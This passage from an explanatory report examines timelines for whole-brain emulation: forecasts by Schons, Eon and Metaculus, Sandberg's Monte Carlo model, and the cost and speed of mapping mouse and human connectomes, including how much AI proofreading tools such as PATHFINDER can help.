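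A project by researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google already provides a partial test of the approach. They recorded about 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish while it performed tasks, then scanned the same animal's brain under an electron microscope. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019, and its members expected to finish the connectome in 2026. If they can't use the data to build a model that predicts the fish's activity well, the early part of Schons's range will look doubtful.

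If the small brain emulation works, he expects the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human emulation by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these estimates optimistic and says the costs could easily be ten times higher. He also says the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, which extends his range for a human emulation to the late 2090s.

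The late 2040s, which people quote as Schons's forecast, is close to the earliest date he considers realistic. His error bars extend only to later dates, so a median that accounted for them would fall well after 2050. The forecast also depends on earlier success with a fly or fish, which lowers the odds further. For example, if a forecaster gives a 70% chance to a successful fly or fish emulation by 2034, and a 50% chance to a mouse by 2045 if that happens, the chance of both is 35%. Schons also expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will almost certainly have to combine data from many animals.

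In May 2026 the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gave the same three to eight years for the fly and the zebrafish, and "a few decades" for the human. The article isn't independent support for these estimates, because it describes the report that Schons led and that Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute co-wrote.

### A mouse in two years?

Eon's target is by far the earliest. The Decoder reported in March 2026 that the company planned to emulate a mouse brain of 70 million neurons within two years, with a human brain as its long-term goal. Nobody has a wiring map of a whole mouse brain. According to Schons, the main programme at the US National Institutes of Health aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. Eon would have to map the whole brain years before that programme, then solve modelling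 problems that nobody has yet solved for the fly brain.

Eon could, however, run 70 million model neurons by 2028 with mostly inferred wiring, much as the Allen Institute and its partners did for the mouse cortex. That would be a simulation by the definitions used here. Eon might well announce such a model as an uploaded mouse, given what it called an uploaded fly. Anyone betting on the target should agree beforehand on what would count as meeting it.

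The McGovern Institute article estimates that mapping a mouse brain will take another 10 to 15 years, and a map is only one of the ingredients. The six researchers it interviewed are cautious in different ways:

- Jeffrey Brown, who builds AI agents to help map brains, says scientists don't agree on what a good enough emulation is and don't even have a list of all the human brain's circuits.
- Davy Deng thinks the most promising path starts with the worm. He wants to add the chemical signatures of its connections and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves to its existing wiring map.
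- Ila Fiete says transferring consciousness could be possible, and that early models based on connectomes show some promise. She sees the hard part as extending them to a whole brain, where nobody knows what most circuits do.
- Alan Jasanoff finds it hard to imagine how it could happen given current knowledge, though he adds "never say never".
- Catherine Liang says whole-brain emulation may become a reality if consciousness depends mainly on how the brain is organised, and she regards the necessary level of detail as an open question.
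- Caitlin Lienkaemper accepts that a detailed simulation might in theory be conscious, but doubts that anyone could confirm it and questions whether the goal is worth pursuing.

Half of these views are about consciousness at least as much as emulation, and a sceptic about machine consciousness could still expect a mouse emulation soon. The most useful evidence about timing here is that people who work close to the problem declined to name a year or weren't asked to.

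### How earlier predictions turned out

In 2009 Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, said that researchers could build a model of the human brain within ten years. Blue Brain had begun in 2005, and Zanichelli and colleagues note that related goals later became part of the European Union's Human Brain Project, which started in 2013. No one had emulated a human brain by 2019. The closest result since then is the 2024 Fudan simulation, which used guessed wiring. Even if that counts as the model Markram described, it came after his deadline.

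People were similarly confident about simulating the worm's brain. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* describes how the engineer Giovanni Idili announced a New Year's resolution on 1 January 2010 to simulate the whole of it. Dalrymple's 2011 prediction that the problem would be solved by 2020 also failed.

Some researchers have changed their minds. Daniel Eth co-wrote a 2013 paper on the prospects for emulation within fifty years. He later commented on Manifold's *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?* that he had become "a lot more pessimistic" about emulation arriving before AGI. Seven traders in that market put the chance of an upload at 38%. Schons became more optimistic. In 2023 he found the idea of emulation absurd, partly because the Wellcome Trust had just estimated that proofreading a mouse connectome would cost $7 billion to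 $21 billion. Three years later he thought the entire map might cost about $100 million.

Only predictions with early dates can be checked so far, so the record doesn't show whether later ones, such as 2070, are too early. People who set out to build an emulation themselves, and promised it within about ten years, have tended to miss their deadlines. Eon's target fits that description closely. Schons's date for the fly fits it less well, because it depends on somebody else providing $100 million, but it is also a short deadline from a person who wants the field to grow.

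### Why the dates disagree

The forecasts differ partly because they are for different milestones. Schons means a generic emulation, while the survey's definition is close to a copy of an individual. Someone could consistently expect the first in the 2050s and the second in the next century. This explanation works less well for small animals. Schons expects a fly emulation by 2034 at the latest, while the median neuroscientist doesn't expect a worm emulation until 2045. The strict standard of indistinguishable behaviour may explain a few of those years, but most of the difference looks like real disagreement about how fast the science will progress.

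Incentives probably matter too. An ambitious target helps a startup attract investors and staff. Zanichelli and colleagues wrote their report partly to "attract new talent" to a very small field. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues disclose in their preprint that their survey was funded by CryoDAO, a group that funds cryopreservation research. One of them works for a brain-preservation organisation and another runs a company that offers to preserve people after death. Such organisations gain if neuroscientists think preserved brains retain memories, although the dates came from the respondents, and a date of 2125 for human emulation is unlikely to attract customers. Academics may feel pressure in the other direction. Deng says people in Silicon Valley lean forward when he mentions whole-brain emulation, while in Boston he tends to get suspicious looks. None of this shows that a particular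 date is wrong, but Eon has published no reasoning for its date that could offset the concern.

Assumptions about AI are the hardest to recover because most of these forecasters never stated them, but they can be partly inferred from the gaps between the dates for different species. The surveyed neuroscientists put 20 years between the worm and the mouse, then another 60 between the mouse and the human. A gap that long makes sense if human labour has to grow with the size of the brain, but less sense if AI does most of the tracing, proofreading and modelling, since software is easy to copy. Most respondents were therefore probably not assuming a large speed-up from AI. Schons leaves only about a decade between mouse and human, but mainly because he assumes a great deal of funding, and he doubts that AI would speed up every step.

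Metaculus users, by contrast, seem to have assumed that AGI will come before the emulation they forecast for 2073. They give a 1% chance that mind uploading will happen before AGI. They don't expect it to follow quickly, either, as will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?* (2024) also stands at 1%. Someone who expects AI to automate research has a reason to move the neuroscientists' 2125 earlier, but making the same adjustment to the Metaculus date would probably count the effect of AI twice.

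## How is a date built up from separate technical requirements?

People produce a forecast such as Metaculus's 2073 by weighing every obstacle at once, so it doesn't show which obstacle the date depends on or how far the date would move if AI removed one. The alternative is to estimate a date for each requirement and then combine the estimates. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) does this for the human brain. Its model picks a random value for each uncertain quantity, calculates the resulting date, and repeats this 100,000 times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the date is, given the model's assumptions.

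### Three requirements

In the model, a human emulation needs a computer that can run it and that some project can afford, a scanner that can image a whole human brain in enough detail, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. It arrives when the last of these does:

T = max(T_computing, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

The computing date depends on three random draws. The first is the level of detail, on the scale from Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap. It follows a bell curve centred on level 5 (electrophysiology) with a standard deviation of one level, so about two-thirds of the draws fall within one level of the centre. The level determines C, the number of operations per second the emulation needs. The second draw is the computing budget, B, which lies between $1 million and $1 billion. Its logarithm is uniformly distributed, so a budget between $1 million and $10 million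 is as likely as one between $100 million and $1 billion.

The third draw is a curve M(t), the computing power that a dollar buys in year t. Sandberg fits an S-shaped curve to historical data that Koh and Magee published in 2006, because physical limits must eventually slow the growth. Each run fits the curve to a different random resample of the data points. The computing date is the first year in which M(t) × B reaches C, though on some curves it never does.

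The other two dates share a starting point, when researchers move from small exploratory scans to an industrial effort aimed at whole brains. This falls somewhere in the 30 years after 2014. A working scanner follows after a delay drawn from a bell curve with a mean of ten years and a standard deviation of ten, based loosely on projects like the mapping of the human genome. If the draw is negative, the model drops the minus sign.

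The delay for neuroscience has a standard deviation of 30 years. It covers the experiments, the software that interprets the images, and the checks on the finished model. Sandberg considers this the hardest part to estimate. Forecasters usually look at how long similar problems took, but here they won't know which problems are similar until much of the work is done.

### One draw by hand

The values in this example are made up, apart from the computing requirement, which comes from the 2008 roadmap.

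| Quantity | Value drawn | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | 5, electrophysiology | The emulation needs 10²² operations per second |
| Budget | $100 million | Each dollar must buy 10¹⁴ operations per second |
| Computing curve | Reaches that price in 2052 | Computing is ready in 2052 |
| Start of serious research | 12 years after 2014 | Work begins in 2026 |
| Scanning | 14 years | The scanner is ready in 2040 |
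| Neuroscience | 35 years | The neuroscience is ready in 2061 |

The emulation arrives in 2061, when the neuroscience is ready. Getting the scanner ten years earlier would not change that date. If AI cut the neuroscience from 35 years to 15, that work would finish in 2041, but computing would not be affordable until 2052, so the emulation would arrive only nine years earlier. Anyone adding AI to such a model should therefore speed up each step separately and take the latest date again, rather than shorten the total time by a single factor.

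The level of detail a brain requires, which a project can't choose, can move the computing date more than the budget can. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, drawing level 4 instead of level 5 brings that date forward by about 27 years, and drawing level 6 pushes it back by about 20. At that rate, going from the largest budget to the smallest delays the date by about 20 years.

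### What the runs produce

With Koh and Magee's data, half of the successful runs produce an emulation before 2064, and 2.4% do so before 2040. Sandberg also tried data that the economist William Nordhaus published in 2001, which raises the chance of an emulation before 2040 to 10%. In another version, he let computing power grow exponentially without levelling off.

| Computing assumption | Median | Middle half | Runs that never succeed | Last to arrive |
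|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Magee, S-curve | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 20% | Computing 56%, neuroscience 35%, scanning 8% |
| Nordhaus, S-curve | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 51% | Computing 32%, neuroscience 51%, scanning 17% |
| Pure exponential | 2115 | 2101–2129 | None in principle | Usually computing |

The dates leave out the runs that never succeed. In the main version, a fifth of the runs fail because computing levels off before it becomes cheap enough. If those runs are included, the chance of an emulation by 2064 is 40%, and it doesn't reach 50% until the early 2070s. With Nordhaus's data, more than half of the runs fail, so the chance never reaches 50%. That version has the earlier median but a lower chance of emulation ever arriving. Sandberg rightly warns against treating the failure rate as a serious estimate of whether emulation is possible, but the medians should still be read with the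 failures in mind.

They also affect which requirement looks like the bottleneck. The last requirement to be met is usually computing in the main version and neuroscience in the Nordhaus version, which uses different data. These results appear to cover only successful runs. They must do so in the Nordhaus version, because computing causes 51% of all runs to fail there but is last in only 32%. When failed runs are included, computing is the obstacle in about 65% of all runs in the main version and 67% in the Nordhaus version. Most of the apparent difference between the versions therefore comes from leaving out the runs that failed because of computing.

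The shape of the curve matters much more than the choice between the two datasets. A pure exponential moves the median to 2115 because it follows the slow long-run trend rather than the faster growth after 2000. The S-curves fit that faster growth but leave the distant future very uncertain. In the main version, the 90% range for the computing power that a dollar buys in 2100 spans 37 orders of magnitude. At the top of the range, a dollar buys more operations per second than a physical limit cited in the paper allows for a kilogram of matter. The 2064 median is therefore largely a forecast of computer prices, and its precision is misleading. Sandberg describes the model as little more than a combination of his own guesses, but it is useful because other people can replace those guesses and see how the forecast changes.

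The last requirement to be met also determines how much warning people get. If it is computing, researchers will already have emulated smaller animals and will be waiting for a computer powerful enough to emulate a human brain. If it is neuroscience, the field may seem stuck for decades until a breakthrough suddenly makes emulation possible.

### Why the latest date is later than any one of them

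Suppose computing, scanning and neuroscience each have an independent 50% chance of being ready by 2050. The chance that all three are ready by then is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. For an even chance of emulation by a given year, each would need about a 79% chance of being ready by that year.

The size of the delay depends on how uncertain the dates are. If all three follow a bell curve centred on 2050 with a standard deviation of 15 years, the median date for the last one is about 2062, compared with about 2054 if the standard deviation is five years. A forecaster who picks the hardest step and uses its median date will therefore tend to predict too early a date, unless that step is almost certain to finish last.

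Talks at Foresight Institute's 2023 workshop show how much a forecast can depend on which technical step it focuses on. Robert McIntyre of Nectome, a brain-preservation company, discussed uploading a human brain within five years. He thought every synapse could be scanned within a year for less than $100 million, and that the type of AI behind language models could learn to interpret the brain's structure. Randal Koene of Carboncopies argued that collecting data isn't enough and that reconstructing the system deserves priority, because the number of possible parameter combinations is enormous and errors accumulate. If those problems take decades to solve, five years could be decades too early for an upload, even if McIntyre is right about the scan.

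The delay shrinks if the dates tend to move together. If one cause made all three requirements early or all three late by the same amount, they would all arrive at the same time. AI that sped up chip design, microscopy and neuroscience together would be such a cause. Treating the three dates as independent would then understate the chance of an early emulation, even if the probabilities for each date were right.

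### What the model leaves out

The model's most important omission is AI that does research. In the model, computers are used only to run the finished emulation. In some runs where scanning or neuroscience is the last requirement to be met, a million dollars of computing could by then run billions of emulations. A world with such cheap computing would probably also have very capable AI, yet neuroscience advances no faster in these runs than in the others. This makes the latest dates in the neuroscience-limited runs particularly doubtful.

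The model links scanning and neuroscience only through their shared starting point. Sandberg suggests adding feedback between them because better scans would probably speed up neuroscience, and vice versa. The model also leaves out the cost of scanning and electricity, although some of its early emulations would use more power than the world generated in 2010. Including these costs would tend to make the dates later. However, the model requires the emulation to run in real time, so a project willing to accept a slower one could succeed earlier.

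There are no animal milestones either, so the model gives no date for a mouse. Subtracting a fixed number of years from 2064 wouldn't give a mouse date, because each requirement shrinks by a different amount. A mouse has about 1,200 times fewer neurons than a human, so if the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, enough for a mouse would become affordable about 20 years sooner. The neuroscience might not arrive much sooner, so it would more often be the last requirement met.

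The start date of the industrial effort also needs updating. If every year between 2014 and 2044 was equally likely, the average start date was 2029. A forecaster who thinks the effort still hasn't begun in late 2026 should rule out the years that have passed, which moves the average to about 2035. The scanning and neuroscience dates then also become about six years later, before any allowance for AI.

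Other requirements may be missing from the model. Alstott (2014) argues in *Will We Hit a Wall?* that most forecasts consider only a fraction of the technologies emulation depends on, and that the rest may include slow ones that delay it. Because the model takes the latest date among its requirements, adding another can make the forecast later or leave it unchanged, but can't make it earlier.

### A fourth requirement and a fifty-year horizon

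*The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (Eth, Foust and Whale, 2014) lists scanning the brain, translating the scan into a model and running the model, and adds simulating a body and an environment. Sandberg mentions a body in his definition of emulation but gives it no date. Adding a date for the body probably wouldn't change his results much, because virtual bodies already exist for flies and we still lack the neuroscience needed to control them properly.

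Eth and his co-authors ask whether emulation will be possible by 2063. The two factors they consider most uncertain are whether tiny probes that could collect data inside a living brain will be developed, and whether the culture around emulation will become cooperative or competitive. They build four scenarios from these uncertainties. In the one they judge most likely, emulation succeeds and people use it for moderately cooperative ends. This is weaker than a prediction that emulation will arrive by 2063, because the most likely of four scenarios can have a probability well below 50%. The main version of Sandberg's model puts the probability of emulation by 2063 at slightly less than 40%, counting failed runs.

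The emphasis on probes for recording from living brains matters more than the time horizon. Sandberg's model includes this recording in its neuroscience delay instead of estimating it separately. Schons thinks that recording whole mouse brains may take another 20 to 50 years to catch up with mapping them. If an emulation needed a recording of every neuron, that step would probably come last. But the step is unnecessary if researchers can infer the missing activity from a map and partial recordings. A forecaster therefore has to decide whether a step is required before estimating when it will be completed.

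### What the Guesstimator calculates

Zanichelli and colleagues published an online calculator, the Budget Guesstimator, with their 2025 report. A user chooses an animal and an imaging method and gets a detailed cost breakdown. The formulas and inputs are public, so anyone who disagrees with a number can change it. Zanichelli and colleagues say in a summary that the calculator also estimates project timelines. Such a timeline presumably shows how long a project would take once funded, not when it will be funded or whether the resulting emulation will work.

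Schons describes a similar budget template for mapping a mouse brain. It assumes a five-year project, 500 cubic millimetres of tissue, 70 million neurons, $50 million for microscopes and 1,000 graphics processors. It then compares the cost of different imaging methods. Because the project's length is assumed, the template can't show when the map will be finished. It also contains no probabilities and doesn't cover turning the map into a working model.

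This template accounts for AI through the cost of proofreading, which a user can lower if they expect software to replace human proofreaders. Schons estimates that a 50- to 100-fold improvement would bring that cost down to about the cost of imaging and storage, after which further improvements would save much less. The published descriptions of the Guesstimator mention no setting for automated research that changes the process itself, such as AI inventing a better microscope or working out how neurons behave.

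A calculator like this could still improve the scanning part of Sandberg's model, which bases its ten-year average on a rough comparison with other large projects. A human brain has roughly 2,000 to 3,600 times the volume of a mouse brain. Schons estimates that going from mouse to human would take about 20 years if costs fall at the pace of Moore's law, the historical trend in computer chips, and perhaps less than a decade if they fall as fast as DNA sequencing costs did. The model gives only a 16% chance that scanning will take more than 20 years from the start of serious work, and that time includes everything before the human scan, including any scan of a mouse brain. Unless costs fall at the faster pace, ten years is probably too short an average, and scanning would be the last requirement met more often than in the model.

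## How quickly could a whole mouse brain be mapped, and what can AI speed up?

A well-funded project could plausibly map a whole mouse brain within five to seven years of starting imaging, provided that the best tracing software works as well on a whole brain as it has on a small piece of one. In 2023 the usual estimate was up to 17 years. Most of the difference comes from AI that makes fewer tracing mistakes for people to correct. The rest of the job is mostly chemistry and microscope time, where AI helps much less.

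### From brain to wiring map

In every method, technicians first pump a chemical fixative through the animal's blood vessels to preserve the tissue's structure. For electron microscopy, they then stain the brain with heavy metals for contrast and cut it into slices about 30 nanometres thick. A cube with the volume of a mouse brain would yield more than 250,000 slices.

For expansion microscopy, researchers instead soak the tissue in a gel that swells in water. Light microscopes can't resolve anything much smaller than 200 nanometres, and many parts of a neuron are ten or twenty times smaller than that. Researchers can now swell tissue to twenty times its original size in every direction, Schons reports. A mouse brain swollen that much would fill about four litres. Preparing one cubic-millimetre block takes perhaps four or five days, nearly all of it spent waiting for gels to set and chemicals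 to soak in. The waiting doesn't add much to the cost, because a laboratory can prepare many blocks at once, but more computing power can't shorten it.

Software aligns the microscope images (registration) and divides them into pieces of neurons (segmentation). Proofreaders then look for splits, which leave one neuron in several pieces, and mergers, which fuse parts of different neurons.

| Step | What takes the time | What AI can do about it |
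|---|---|---|
| Fixing and staining | Chemical reactions | Suggest better recipes, which people still have to test |
| Slicing or expanding | Cutting, gels and waiting | Run robots and spot damaged tissue early |
| Imaging | Microscope hours | Save some hours by scanning easy regions faster |
| Aligning and tracing | Computing | Make it cheaper and more accurate |
| Proofreading | Human labour | Replace most of it |

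### The 2023 baseline

Most cost estimates for a mouse map start from *Scaling up connectomics*, a report by Wellcome, a British research foundation. The report proposes a whole mouse connectome as a goal for the next 10 to 15 years, and estimates that proofreading it with the tools of the time might take about 100,000 person-years. Schons puts the cost at $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading. Twenty electron microscopes would run continuously for about five years and produce roughly 500 petabytes of images, and the whole project would take up to 17 years.

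*A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) adapts the same report and includes another large expense, $400 million a year for two years of registration and segmentation. Payne, who works at E11 Bio, a non-profit that develops mapping technology, says proofreading accounts for more than 95% of the total cost. That is true only at the top of Wellcome's range, and proofreading's share falls to about 86% at the bottom.

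The 100,000 person-years could easily be too low. Spread over 70 million neurons, it allows about three hours for each, whereas Schons says a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. The gap may be partly because more than half of a mouse's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are very small. Scaling up from the fly also gives a higher figure. UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain* says that proofreading the female fly's brain took 33 person-years, or just under half an hour per neuron. A mouse brain is about 6,500 times the size of a fly's by Payne's figure and about 10,000 times by others, so the same effort per cubic millimetre would take between 215,000 and 330,000 person-years.

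Cost per neuron has fallen far, but mostly in small animals. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate $16,500 per neuron for the original worm map and roughly $100 for recent larval zebrafish projects. For rodents, Schons puts proofreading alone at about $1,000 per neuron, several times what Wellcome's totals imply. Mapping a whole brain for $1 billion would require a total cost of about $14 per neuron for a mouse and about one cent for a human.

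### Software that makes fewer mistakes

Google's PATHFINDER, released in 2025, produced the largest reported gain. It divides the images into fragments of neurons, proposes ways to join them, and scores how closely each result resembles a real neuron. The scoring network was trained on thousands of reconstructions that people had checked. In *Accelerating Neuron Reconstruction with PATHFINDER*, Januszewski, Templier and colleagues tested the system on all the axons in a block of mouse cortex and found that it made about a tenth as many errors as the best earlier software. They calculate that people could therefore proofread a whole mouse brain up to 84 times as fast as earlier estimates assumed.

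Schons gives the new rate as about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue per hour. At that rate, proofreading 500 cubic millimetres would take about 7.4 million hours, or 3,700 person-years of 2,000 hours each, which is roughly six minutes per neuron. This total is 27 times less than Wellcome's 100,000 person-years, a smaller drop than an 84-fold gain would produce, probably because the two sources start from different baselines. If an 84-fold gain ends at 67,200 cubic microns an hour, it must have started at 800. At that earlier rate a mouse brain would take more than 300,000 person-years, which is within the range scaled up from the fly. The new rate is therefore the better basis for forecasts, because it gives 3,700 person-years whichever baseline was right.

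All this assumes that the rate holds across a whole brain, which nobody has tested. The test images came from a method that produces unusually clean data, but a project lasting years will also produce torn slices and poorly stained patches. Errors also accumulate along longer axons. If the software makes one error per 10 millimetres of axon, it would trace a 1-millimetre stretch correctly about 90% of the time, but an axon with 50 millimetres of branches less than 1% of the time. Mergers also do more damage in a whole brain because they can fuse two complete neurons, with thousands of synapses each, rather than two short fragments.

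Other tools have produced smaller gains. In *Autoproof*, Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained a model on proofreaders' past decisions about the male fly's nervous system and found that it could deliver 90% of the value of one proofreading procedure at a fifth of the cost. The model also attached 200,000 loose fragments to neurons, which would have taken people about four years of work. The target error rate was around 3%, which would mean some 6,000 wrong attachments. *Probe-EM* (2026) reports a 33.4% cut in manual proofreading time. These gains can't simply be multiplied together, since the tools probably fix many of the same errors.

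A project could also stop proofreading earlier. Martinez, Matelsky and colleagues (2026) show in *Connectome quality converges predictably to reveal optimal stopping points during proofreading* that simple measures of the whole network approach stable values as corrections accumulate. A team can use this to judge when more editing is no longer worthwhile. Stopping early would help most with a generic emulation, which can tolerate more tracing mistakes than a copy of one particular animal.

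### Neurons with barcodes

E11 Bio is trying to make neurons easier to tell apart. Its PRISM method genetically engineers each neuron to produce a random combination of protein tags, which coloured antibodies reveal. With 18 tags, there are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible combinations. When software loses track of an axon at a blurry spot, it can look for the same combination on the other side.

A mouse brain has far more neurons than there are tag combinations, so about 270 neurons would share each combination even if the tags were spread evenly. But the software only has to tell a neuron from its neighbours. If 1,000 other neurons have branches near the gap, the chance that any of them has the same combination is about 0.4%. This calculation assumes that every tag appears in half the neurons and that the microscope reads each tag correctly, so results in real tissue will be worse.

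Barcodes also take up microscope time. A light microscope can distinguish perhaps four to six colours in one pass, so reading 18 tags takes several rounds of staining and imaging. If microscopes become the bottleneck, barcodes could delay the map even if they save labour.

Payne described a pilot study in part of a mouse's hippocampus. He planned to increase both the imaged volume and the number of barcodes about tenfold each year, which would produce a whole mouse connectome by the end of 2029. Five such increases would multiply each by about 100,000. He also conceded that the software needs much more work before proofreading stops being the bottleneck.

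PRISM builds on recent advances in expansion microscopy, including LICONN. LICONN can distinguish details about 20 nanometres apart sideways and 50 nanometres in depth, fine enough to trace neurons and find their synapses with an ordinary light microscope. One demonstration took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre, roughly one 500,000th of a mouse brain.

### What an 80-fold gain would leave

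If PATHFINDER's 80-fold gain applied in full to Wellcome's figures, the cost of proofreading would fall from $7–21 billion to $88–263 million. Adding $200–300 million for imaging brings the total to roughly $290–560 million. Proofreading would account for 30–47% of that total, so even perfect software could reduce it by no more than that share.

Those sums leave out registration and segmentation. Payne expects more efficient software to make segmentation 10 to 100 times cheaper, and light microscopes to match electron microscopes at a tenth of the cost. The table shows the cost in millions of dollars as these gains are added one at a time. It also applies the segmentation saving to registration, which is an optimistic assumption.

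| | 2023 estimate | Proofreading 80 times cheaper | Computing also 10–100 times cheaper | Imaging also 10 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging | 200–300 | 200–300 | 200–300 | 20–30 |
| Registration and segmentation | 800 | 800 | 8–80 | 8–80 |
| Proofreading | 7,000–21,000 | 88–263 | 88–263 | 88–263 |
| Total | 8,000–22,100 | 1,090–1,360 | 300–640 | 115–370 |

Schons's estimate of about $100 million for a mouse map is therefore slightly lower than the cost would be with all these gains combined. Combining them is also questionable, because PATHFINDER's result comes from electron microscopy and the cheap imaging from light microscopy, and nobody has shown the same proofreading gain on images of expanded tissue. Elsewhere in the same essay, Schons estimates that the first mouse connectome would cost in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars even if proofreading is basically automated,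 which seems easier to defend.

The conclusion that better software can save little more money also depends on the factor of 80. If the gain over Wellcome's estimate is only 27-fold, proofreading still costs $260–780 million, or 56–72% of the combined cost of imaging and proofreading. Better software could then still save a lot of money.

Imaging time sets a firmer limit on the schedule. If imaging takes five of Wellcome's 17 years, infinitely fast software would shorten the project to five years, a 3.4-fold speed-up. Today's software might already come close, because a thousand proofreaders could finish 3,700 person-years of work in under four years and could start during imaging. Allowing up to two more years for processing after the last image gives a range of five to seven years.

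### A hundred microscope-years

Twenty microscopes running for five years do 100 microscope-years of imaging. A project can finish sooner only by using more microscopes or faster ones. Forty microscopes of the same speed would take two and a half years, and 100 would take one.

*Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (2026) gives a rough price of $10 million for the newest multi-beam electron microscope it lists. Twenty of them would use up most of Wellcome's imaging budget. A hundred would cost about $1 billion, although they could later be used to map other brains.

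AI can make each microscope somewhat faster. A system called SmartEM scans a region quickly, predicts where software will have trouble tracing neurons, and rescans those places slowly. In one sample of mouse cortex, about three-quarters of the regions needed no more than 150 nanoseconds per pixel for accurate tracing, while the hardest needed up to 1,200. A microscope that scans everything at the pace of the hardest regions wastes a lot of time on the rest. This method is probably harder to use on a multi-beam microscope, because its dozens of beams move together.

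New kinds of microscope could save far more. A 500-cubic-millimetre mouse brain contains about 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels (three-dimensional pixels) if each is 10 nanometres across. The same list gives a speed of 7 × 10¹² voxels an hour for photoemission electron microscopy, so one microscope could image the whole brain in about eight years. The list's figures are meant to be accurate only to an order of magnitude. Its figure for multi-beam microscopes is 10¹¹ voxels an hour, and Wellcome's schedule would require nearly six times that speed from each one.

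Expansion microscopy is another option, but it is currently too slow. At the pace of the LICONN demonstration, imaging a mouse brain would take about 370 microscope-years, nearly four times the figure in Wellcome's plan. Light-sheet microscopes illuminate a thin layer of tissue and photograph it all at once. Judging by the rough figures in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, the fastest are 10 to 100 times as fast as the confocal microscopes used in expansion work. At that speed, a mouse brain would take between 4 and 40 microscope-years. But so far, the fast instruments have worked at resolutions too coarse for tracing every neuron. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) compares electron and expansion microscopy and concludes that a mouse connectome "might be within reach in the near future", while a human one is more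 distant.

AI might help design such microscopes, but people still have to build them, test them on real tissue and find out why the first ones fail. Until those microscopes work, planners should assume something like Wellcome's 100 microscope-years.

### Where the maps stand in late 2026

The largest complete map is still of a fly. On 3 September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the publication of the male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, calling it "the largest brain map to date". The data were already in use in 2025, so the announcement doesn't show a sudden increase in mapping speed. Its preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, describes proofreading as the most labour-intensive step and checking the entire segmentation as "intractable", so people concentrated on the fragments with the most synapses.

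Other projects still depend on people too. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* credits academic neurobiologists, dedicated proofreading teams and citizen scientists for a recent map of a fly's brain and nerve cord. Zanichelli and colleagues report that several whole larval zebrafish brains had been scanned and segmented by late 2025, with proofreading under way.

The best-known mouse dataset covers about a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. In *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, the MICrONS Consortium (2025) describes more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses, along with recordings from about 75,000 neurons in the same mouse. By September 2024 the map included 1,046,656 proofreading edits, but people had corrected only some of the neurons, and some far more completely than others, because research projects needed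 different cells. E11 Bio (2025) describes the state of the art as a complete fly brain and millimetre-scale pieces of mouse and human brain.

A whole mouse brain is about 500 times larger than the biggest of those pieces. The NIH programme's target for 2028 is a thirtieth of a mouse brain, or about 15 cubic millimetres, which would be a large step. Its target for 2033 is the infrastructure for a complete map, which may not include the finished map itself. If full-scale imaging started only in 2033 and took five years, it would end in 2038.

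Other groups have the same goal. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology* describes a 2024 grant to a British team that wants to map complete vertebrate brains and eventually the mouse. E11's plan points to 2029, but no group appears to have begun imaging a whole mouse brain at synaptic resolution. This is consistent with a forecast by John Ngai, who directs the NIH's BRAIN Initiative. He expected researchers to need at least five years before they could start, according to a 2021 Simons Foundation article.

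If a fully funded scan begins between 2028 and 2030 and takes the estimated five to seven years, the map would be finished between about 2033 and 2037. Faster microscopes could bring this forward. A failed attempt to prepare a whole brain, or a funding gap between the pilot and the full project, would delay it. E11's date can be met only if nearly everything works the first time.

### From a mouse to a human

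Imaging time grows with brain volume. Wellcome's estimate of 100 microscope-years for a mouse brain becomes about 240,000 for a human brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres. Schons estimates the cost of a human map by multiplying the mouse cost by 1,000. That multiplier is close to the ratio of neurons, so it is probably too low for imaging.

An informal 2026 estimate, with an appendix written mostly by an AI model, is that scanning a human brain would take only 16,000 microscope-years. At the speed of LICONN's demonstration, the scan would take about 900,000 microscope-years. The estimate divides that figure by 56 because a fast light-sheet microscope is 56 times faster than the one used in the demonstration. The arithmetic is correct, but the faster microscope's resolution is too coarse for the job, so the estimate assumes a microscope that nobody has yet demonstrated. Using the 10- to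 100-fold range instead gives roughly 9,000 to 90,000 microscope-years. Extra rounds of staining to read barcodes or identify molecules would multiply any of these figures.

A scan that takes 16,000 microscope-years needs 3,200 microscopes running continuously to finish in five years. World production of comparable research microscopes is a few hundred a year, according to the same informal estimate, so a human project would first have to expand microscope manufacturing. Perfect tracing software written by AI would not shorten that stage, though robots and better factory planning might.

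Software matters much more for a human map than for a mouse map. At PATHFINDER's reported rate, proofreading a human brain would take about nine million person-years. Cutting that to 10,000 would require a further improvement of nearly 900-fold. In practice, software would have to trace almost every neuron without human help.

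## Can AI work out how neurons respond and learn?

AI can already help researchers fit models of how neurons respond over a few seconds, but existing data are probably not enough for it to work out how brains learn. Researchers can record a neuron's responses to many stimuli in an afternoon, but they can't track all the synapses in a brain through a week of learning. A complete map of a mouse brain would help with both problems but wouldn't be enough to solve either.

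### What a wiring map leaves out

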